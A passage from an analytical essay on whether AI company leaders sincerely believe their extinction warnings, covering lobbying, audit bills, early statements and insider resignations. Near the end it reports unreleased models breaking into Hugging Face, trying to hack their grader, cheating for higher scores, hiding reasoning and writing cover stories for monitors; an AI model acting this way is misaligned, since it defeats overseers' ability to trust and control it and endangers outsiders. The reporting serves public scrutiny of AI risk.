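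The campaign money also fits poorly with Andreessen's 2023 theory, which described AI executives and start-up investors as opponents in a fight over regulation. In August 2025 his firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million in commitments that opposed most state regulation of AI. It chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave as an individual, not on OpenAI's behalf, but if OpenAI wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, it is hard to see why its president would pay to defeat a sponsor of such rules. Anthropic spent on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

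### The fight over audits in Massachusetts

By then Bores was the New York politician OpenAI liked least, according to the headline of Gioino (2026), *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*. In September 2026, as OpenAI's staff warned publicly about the pace of AI, he posted that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, according to Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

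The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require independent reviews of frontier models at least every 120 days. Reviewers would look for risks that a model could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage, and their findings would be public. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that OpenAI preferred the law in Illinois, where an auditor checks once a year that a lab is following its own safety rules. Donnie Fowler, who ran OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

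Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Supporting the proposal was less risky for Anthropic than it might seem, because the state could not use a bad review to halt development. The reviews would still have given the public an outsider's opinion of Anthropic's models three times a year, and its two main competitors did not want their own models reviewed this way.

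Bores's charge is therefore broadly right about Massachusetts, although OpenAI did not hide its opposition there. The company had begun to change its position on audits. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reported that on 15 September OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. OpenAI had never before supported such a federal requirement. According to Axios, the company also said it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, which no government yet required. Massachusetts still had no audit requirement in December. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported that the audit provision was stuck in negotiations with the state House, which had passed its own bill without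 it, and would lapse on 5 January.

### Asking for rules and resisting them

The records of OpenAI and Google suggest a different charge from LeCun's, that the companies call for regulation but resist specific bills. Critics can make this charge without assuming that the companies plan to crush start-ups. A company that praises regulation in speeches gains a reputation for responsibility, and if it then defeats or delays each bill, it also avoids the cost of being regulated.

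Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and the use of rules against competitors came up in only three interviews. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies steered the policy debate by deciding which problems got attention, and in 13 they mentioned direct lobbying. Wei and colleagues count it as capture when a company weakens or prevents rules, but only if the result harms the public. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had reached that point.

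One reason the experts gave for discounting competition is now out of date. An interviewee said that AI companies were not trying to build barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at very high valuations and had much more to protect. Axios noted that they and Google already employed the lawyers, security teams and technical staff a certification system would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. None of the three chief executives' proposals had become law, so it was not yet known whether the final terms would spare small developers.

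A defender of the companies can answer that supporting regulation doesn't require supporting every bill. Fifty different state laws might well confuse developers without making anyone safer, as OpenAI has consistently argued. The argument would be more persuasive if OpenAI had pressed as hard for a binding federal law while it was opposing state ones. It told the Senate in 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous, and first backed a federal audit requirement sixteen months later.

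### Anthropic's draft bill

Until October 2026, Anthropic had the best claim to be an exception. That June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had previously asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and an early law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He now thought the risks were clear enough for the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

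Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The company wanted any override to be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

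When Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, the loudest critics thought it too weak. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

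Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of releasing it. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. Hashim did consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that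 escape containment.

Cheap audits would do little to bankrupt small rivals, so the draft fits Stigler's theory no better than OpenAI's lobbying does. Hashim thought the draft showed that Anthropic wanted protection from a "capricious executive branch" that had targeted it. The company had some reason for that fear, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court and the government had intervened that summer to restrict its newest models. In June Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism, and requiring a court order is one such safeguard. But that month he had also compared his proposed regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an aircraft without first winning a lawsuit.

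According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He added that the draft left out some things the company eventually wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that lawmakers treat a bill a company circulates as what it is asking for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that Amodei acknowledged mistakes on 7 December and said he had not read the text.

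Like the draft, Anthropic's objections to a separate bill suggest reluctance about enforcement. Three senators were close to agreeing on the bill when disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, relaying a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. Elsewhere, too, Anthropic has supported more disclosure and outside testing than OpenAI or Google, but has been much more cautious about letting officials act on the results.

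### Whether a sincere executive should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks arguments about Amodei's motives miss the point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, though he does not say the same of Altman or Musk. Karpf was responding to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei called for slower development, with outside evaluators working inside every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democratic countries and coordination with China.

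Karpf objects that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He argues that each of the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way. His main example is the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they earn far less, they will eventually apply to work there. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

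Karpf overstates parts of his case. He says that Anthropic supports only rules that favour it, but almost any rule favours a company that already follows it, so a sincerely careful company would look much the same. He also says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, although Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block models. The October draft, which appeared a month after Karpf's essay, is better evidence for his argument than what he had at the time.

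Karpf's central argument does not depend on those claims. An executive who sincerely fears his product will still judge proposed rules partly by how they affect his company, perhaps without noticing. Karpf would rather see the government use the powers it has, and he cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. Congress has not let Amodei write the rules. When he again asked it to apply his proposals to every frontier company, Terry (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

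## The view that the signers meant what they signed

Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei believes what he says, but not that Altman does. Yet of the three chief executives who signed the extinction statement, Altman gave the plainest early warning. He published it ten months before he had an AI laboratory, when he had no product to sell and no rivals to hold back. The early evidence is weaker for Hassabis and Amodei.

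### Altman in 2015

In February 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young technology companies. That month he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his personal blog. The post argued that people should fear a machine more intelligent than any human. An engineered virus was a more certain danger, he wrote, but it would probably leave some people alive. The machine might get rid of people without hating them, just to take the resources they use, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman recalled from his time in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reached their goals in ways nobody had predicted. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but assume it was far off.

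In a second post, reproduced with the first on the LessWrong page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman asked the United States and all other governments to regulate the technology. He thought America would need a new agency. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to keep their computers off any network, let outsiders review parts of the code and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He thought superhuman AI could solve many of humanity's problems, but that a good outcome was "not the default case".

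In 2015, when Altman had no AI company to protect from competitors, he asked for an agency broadly similar to the licensing agency he proposed to the Senate in 2023. But his remark at the time that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" looks less innocent in hindsight, because within months he was planning a laboratory of his own.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and promised to support all regulation, according to the court records in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman had no reason to expect the public to read the email, which makes it useful evidence. But Musk already feared AI and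 became OpenAI's biggest initial donor, so Altman also had a reason to sound worried.

Early that June, Altman told a conference that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported that he also said he had just invested in a company doing such research. At the same conference, he joked about the end of the world and the great companies that would precede it.

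Later in June he sent Musk a plan for the laboratory, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". To reduce conflicts of interest, the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. Altman also wanted to delay a public letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, because he expected more people to support the letter then. His concern about safety may have been as real as it was in February, but he was now also timing his public warnings to suit the laboratory's launch.

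OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. The version on OpenAI's website no longer includes the word "safely".

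A nonprofit has no shares that can make its founders rich, so if Altman expected the laboratory to succeed, he was giving up a great deal of money. The arrangement lasted until 2019, when OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff and set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. The founders may well have meant their original promise, but it is weaker evidence of their priorities because they dropped it once it became expensive.

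### Hassabis and the sale to Google

DeepMind's bluntest early warnings came from Shane Legg, who founded the company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In 2011 Legg predicted that humans would probably become extinct eventually and that technology would play a part. He called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. Legg told TIME that he used to raise the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can, to see how people reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers". Hassabis chose to build a company with Legg, so he certainly knew the argument, but that doesn't show that he made it himself.

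DeepMind also had early links to people who worried about superhuman AI. Hassabis first named the company in public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by one of the first organisations to study the danger. His talk was about neuroscience. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Thiel went on to provide £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. At the 2009 summit, Thiel had said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of superhuman AI arriving too late. The summit gave Hassabis contact with safety thinkers, but he went there to raise money.

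DeepMind's sale to Google for $600 million in January 2014 is better evidence. Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell, and that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement during the negotiations. Under its terms, if DeepMind ever built AGI, an Ethics Board would control it and Google could not simply take it over. Hodson relied mostly on anonymous sources, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

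A founder who cared only about the price would probably not have asked for this, since a buyer should pay less for a technology it cannot fully control. But the wish to keep power over his life's work would also lead a founder to ask for it. One of Hodson's sources said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board, which suggests that the agreement protected their control as well as the public.

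The board did little that outsiders could see. The Guardian repeatedly asked who was on it and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different history by the researcher Andreas Kirsch, in which the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and then effectively lapsed. Hassabis came to prefer building trust inside Google, and said, "Safety isn't about governance structures."

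In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent months trying to prevent the deal, resigned. Hassabis maintained that DeepMind's principles had not changed, although he had co-written the 2025 post that removed Google's ban on weapons work. Mowshowitz considers the contract a breach of the promises that came with the sale. Military use is a separate issue from extinction, so none of this shows that Hassabis had stopped fearing AGI. It does mean that the safeguard he negotiated in 2014 constrained Google very little.

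Hassabis told TIME that careless AI developers are experimenters who don't realise "they're holding dangerous material". He has also been open about the pressure to compete with them. Some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime", according to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

### Amodei from Google to Anthropic

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of his 2015 posts and singled out "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". Amodei was therefore discussing the extinction argument with Altman before OpenAI existed, when there was no company to promote. This shows that he was interested in the argument, though not that he agreed with it.

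His first major publication on the subject came in June 2016, when he worked at Google Brain. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They explained five research problems using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
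- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn which objects people want to keep, although it can't ask them about every item.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits that worked in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

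The list is still relevant. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also tried to hack the system grading them, which is reward hacking on a larger scale than a robot turning off its camera.

But the paper did not warn of extinction. Amodei and his coauthors expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity" and complained that extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Amodei may not have been very worried about extinction in 2016, or he may have been worried but thought that other researchers would listen more readily to talk of vases and mops. Altman's thanks to Amodei the year before slightly favour the second explanation. The paper is good evidence that Amodei cared about safety long before Anthropic existed, but weak evidence that he expected a catastrophe.

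Amodei's departure from OpenAI at the end of 2020 is hard to interpret. He might have left because he thought OpenAI careless and wanted to build a safer laboratory, or because he wanted to run his own company.

Anthropic's stated aim has been a "race to the top". The company would try to prove that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If customers and researchers preferred the safer company, its rivals would have to improve their own safety. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

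In the same essay, the one Karpf attacked, Amodei explained why he wants AI at all. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes this will expect each year of delay to mean more deaths, and can be badly frightened of AI and still want it soon. Critics who treat building AI as proof that executives don't believe their own warnings tend to leave this out.

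### What the heads of larger companies say

If extinction warnings serve the technology industry, the people with the most money at stake should be repeating them. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in late 2024. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Lovely found that Musk was the only current head of a large technology firm to state explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. The others mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it.

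| Executive | Company | Date | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | June 2023 | "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | 2018 | The threat of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | November 2023 | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" |
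| Tim Cook | Apple | June 2023 | Called for regulation, but did not answer a question about extinction |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | April 2023 | The downside is that "humanity loses control of the technology" |

Pichai is a partial exception, although the CBS programme that interviewed him presented his remark as about disinformation and fake images. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the extinction statement, though Nadella did not.

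Zuckerberg was already objecting to talk of doom almost a decade before the statement. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invites Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tries to persuade him to tone down his talk of danger. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.

Executives who don't warn about AI in public may still believe it is dangerous. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly believes that AI could kill everyone and has dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist". Lovely's comparison measures what executives choose to say, which is the right measure if the question is whether the warnings are good for business.

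The best reply came from a reader of Lovely's article, who argued that these companies have different market strategies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so they need investors to believe that it will transform everything. Microsoft and Amazon already have enormous businesses that a public scare or a strict law might damage. The reader quoted an academic paper, *Open (For Business)*, which describes Microsoft benefiting from two opposite arguments at once. Its subsidiary GitHub defended open-source AI, while its partner OpenAI argued that the most powerful models should stay closed. On this view, Microsoft could let Altman issue the warnings while Nadella reassured customers.

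This reply defends the advertising theory against Lovely's comparison, but only by narrowing it. The narrower theory doesn't explain why "Big Tech" promotes extinction stories, since most of Big Tech doesn't. Two companies also fit it poorly. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, and its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT, yet Huang talks about microwaves. Hassabis signed even though he worked for one of the diversified giants and had no outside investors to impress.

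### How Altman's tone changed

If a specialised laboratory raises money by predicting catastrophe, its chief executive should predict catastrophe more often as he needs more money. For about three years, Altman predicted it less often as he needed more. In November 2023, less than six months after he signed the extinction statement, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He expected "the best world ever". Lovely noted that the only harm Altman specified in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he published in September 2024, was disruption to jobs.

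By February 2025 Altman was describing AGI as, in one sense, "just another tool" in a long line that includes electricity and the transistor. That June, in a post titled *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He still listed alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people really want, as the first thing to solve, but his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling. In 2015 he had warned that progress might "go vertical" and get out of control very quickly, but he now thought that "the singularity happens bit by bit".

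In September 2025, when he was preparing to raise enormous sums, he posted a proposal for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week and promised to explain the financing later in the year. He suggested that with ten gigawatts, AI might find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, but he did not mention extinction.

Lovely offers two explanations for the change. As the companies grew, their leaders had to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators, and most of the industry did not want regulation. The leaders may also have become less worried as they watched AI develop. Whichever mattered more, Lovely thinks the companies no longer needed stories of doom to attract money or engineers, if they ever had. Amodei's emphasis shifted too. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things might go with AI, partly to counter his reputation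 as a pessimist.

Altman's tone changed again in 2026, the year of the Hugging Face break-in, when he called for international certification of AI companies and then for a slowdown. Hassabis also became more urgent but remained vague about what he feared. In an essay that year, he wrote that "experts disagree" about the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, complained that the disagreement was over whether the chance of total catastrophe was about 5 percent or at least 50. Mowshowitz noted that a casual reader could think Hassabis was worried about jobs. Hassabis would presumably have mentioned extinction if he were using it as a sales pitch.

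Altman's record from 2023 to 2025 therefore fits poorly with the advertising theory, but it does little to show that he is candid either. If he speaks of danger less when he faces the threat of regulation and more after a public accident, his words at any given time, including May 2023, are a poor guide to his beliefs. Lovely reasonably puts more trust in what the founders said a decade earlier.

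### What a signature is worth

Economists use the term "costly signal" for an act that shows what someone believes because a person who did not believe it would lose more by doing it. Hinton's departure from Google is an example, since leaving would have been strange if he thought the danger was imaginary. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, by contrast, gave up almost nothing by signing a 22-word sentence.

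Altman's 2015 posts were cheap too. Their value as evidence comes from the absence of a motive, because a man who did not fear AI had little reason to write them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, covers both cases:

new odds of sincerity = old odds × (chance of the evidence if he is sincere ÷ chance of the evidence if he is not)

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method. Nobody has measured them.

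| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the extinction statement in 2023 | 80% | 70% | 1.14 |
| Publishes a long warning before he has an AI company | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| The same warning, if he was already planning a company | 30% | 15% | 2 |

Suppose a reader begins with even odds that Altman is sincere. A sincere executive would probably sign the statement, but so would one who wanted publicity or hoped for favourable rules. The signature therefore raises the probability of sincerity only from 50 to 53 percent. The early warning multiplies the odds by six, raising the probability to about 87 percent. A more suspicious reader, who began at four to one against, would end at about 63 percent.

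The result depends heavily on what Altman was planning in February 2015, three months before he proposed a laboratory to Musk. If he already had the laboratory in mind, the blog posts might have been a way to establish himself as a responsible person to run it. The ratio in the last row would then apply, and the reader who started at even odds would end at about 70 percent.

It would also be a mistake to multiply the odds by six again for the conference remarks and again for the emails. They came from the same man within five months, and anyone who had written the posts was likely to say similar things afterwards. Evidence from 2015 also cannot prove what Altman believed in 2023, because he might have changed his mind in the eight years between.

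The same method is less useful for Hassabis and Amodei. Legg's warnings are evidence of his own sincerity, but only indirect evidence of Hassabis's. Many researchers with no fear of extinction would have been willing to write a paper about cleaning robots, so Amodei's ratio is probably closer to one than Altman's. Lovely also quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine. The employee's anonymity and position in the industry weaken this evidence, but people find it harder to keep up a pretence among colleagues for years than in a press release.

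### Beliefs that suit the believer

All of this evidence is about whether the men believed what they said, but a person can sincerely believe something for bad reasons. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, as long as they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. AI executives have unusually good justifications to draw on. Altman wanted to build AI and concluded that nobody could stop it and that someone other than Google should build it first. Amodei wanted AI's medical benefits and concluded that the world needed a careful company at the frontier.

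The belief that AI might kill everyone is mostly inconvenient for someone who wants to build it, so it deserves less suspicion than Altman's belief that he in particular should build it. That second belief is extremely convenient for him, and it relies on the replacement argument, that a less careful company would take his place if he stopped. His 2015 blog posts are good evidence that he held the first belief, but they don't show that the second is true, or that he would have accepted it if it had required him to stay at Y Combinator.

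Even the belief in danger can flatter the person who holds it. In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new company and who would control it. Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that if the project succeeded, this would turn out to have been "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen". Four people who thought this about their own meetings might find it hard to leave the work.

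In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman made a rare admission that money had swayed them. They feared that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, but they had not objected. They wrote that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" influence their decisions, and that they had stopped worrying about control because their shares seemed good enough. Less than two years earlier, the nonprofit they worked for had promised to be free of this kind of financial pressure. Nothing in the email suggests that they had stopped believing in the danger, but they had paid less attention to it when the terms were attractive.

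One way to detect a motivated belief is to see whether it changes when it starts to hurt the believer's interests. Amodei now wants AI companies to slow down, although he still thinks that pausing in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He may be right about 2023, but that view also let Anthropic keep building. He says the coordinated slowdown he wants now would spare the companies from "sacrificing commercial advantage". His change of mind counts in his favour, but he has not yet had to choose between slowing down and protecting Anthropic's commercial position.

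Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully, because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" His only reply in the published thread came the next morning, when he wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

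## The view that sincere belief makes the conduct worse

If Altman, Hassabis and Amodei meant what they signed, they thought AI might kill everyone and went on building it. Some critics who share that fear find this much harder to forgive than if the warnings had been a sales pitch. Exaggerating the danger of a harmless product misleads customers, but an executive who believes the danger is real is gambling with the lives of people who have never heard of him.

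Researchers linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the starkest version of this view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quoted the extinction statement and wrote that laboratories are building "tech that is likely to cause human extinction". Their co-authors included Soares and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### The argument from consent

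These critics rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it comes down to four steps:

1. The executives think there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone.
2. The people who would die have not agreed to run that risk.
3. It is wrong to impose such a risk on people without their agreement, whatever the motive.
4. An executive who believes in the danger is therefore more to blame than one who does not, because he knows what he is imposing.

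American criminal law treats knowledge similarly. Under the Model Penal Code, which many states have used as a template, a negligent person fails to notice a serious risk that he should have noticed, while a reckless one "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The law usually punishes recklessness more severely. By that standard, an executive who thought extinction was a fantasy would at worst be negligent. Signing the extinction statement counts against an executive because it is evidence that he knew of the risk.

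The claim about consent has to allow for consent given through legislatures, because nobody could ask eight billion people individually, and a rule against imposing any risk without permission would ban driving. Legislatures set speed limits and require licences, and voters can remove the legislators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise uses a guideline that a reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade works out at about 1 percent a year, which is a hundred times the nuclear figure and for a far worse outcome. No legislature has approved any such figure for AI.

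The companies could point out that the US government wants them to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. An elected government's support is a kind of consent, but the US government governs only about 4 percent of the world's population. Bessent also did not tell Americans that he had accepted a one-in-ten chance of their deaths.

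Soares stops short of the full argument. Soares (2026), writing as So8res in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, asked whether being more careful than one's rivals could make it moral to build something that endangers everyone. He was not sure, but he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility also has a greater one, "to do everything in your power to change the circumstances", and he thought Amodei was failing at it. When the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, by Soares's account, and said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

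That complaint is directly relevant to consent, because people cannot agree to a risk if the person imposing it won't describe it. Amodei has described the dangers at length in his essays, though the essays probably reach far fewer people than a television interview.

### Resignations and doubts inside the companies

By 2026 some of the harshest critics were people who had helped to build the models. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and left the industry, he wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued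 that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such powerful systems, which is close to the argument from consent.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, added that the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than any human. His 10 percent is a personal judgement, and another expert could reasonably give a very different number. His admission that there is no plan is more informative, because he would be among the first to know of one. Stanciuc thought the exchange exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone believes in the risk but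 doubts they can stop alone.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that the industry was on course to expose society to "an unprecedented level of risk". He vouched for the sincerity of Hubinger, his former manager, pointing out that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. Many safety researchers, Benton wrote, feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. He didn't accept that this was inevitable, writing that "this is technology that we are choosing to build".

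Yet Benton did not demand a halt. He thought that even keeping progress at its current pace, instead of the much faster one the companies want, could be a win. His main complaint was that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to report accidents and near-misses, disclose how quickly their models were improving and submit to independent assessment, and he was joining METR, which does such assessments. These measures would not amount to consent, but they would give people information they need to object to the risks.

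OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Reinforcement learning had made the models better at cheating for a higher score, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

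Two dozen anonymous people are a small part of two large companies, and some of them worked elsewhere. But they described particular models they knew about, which makes their fears more concrete than Hubinger's percentage. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company was right about that, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. A model can therefore put outsiders at risk before its release.

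### "Not a safe AI company"

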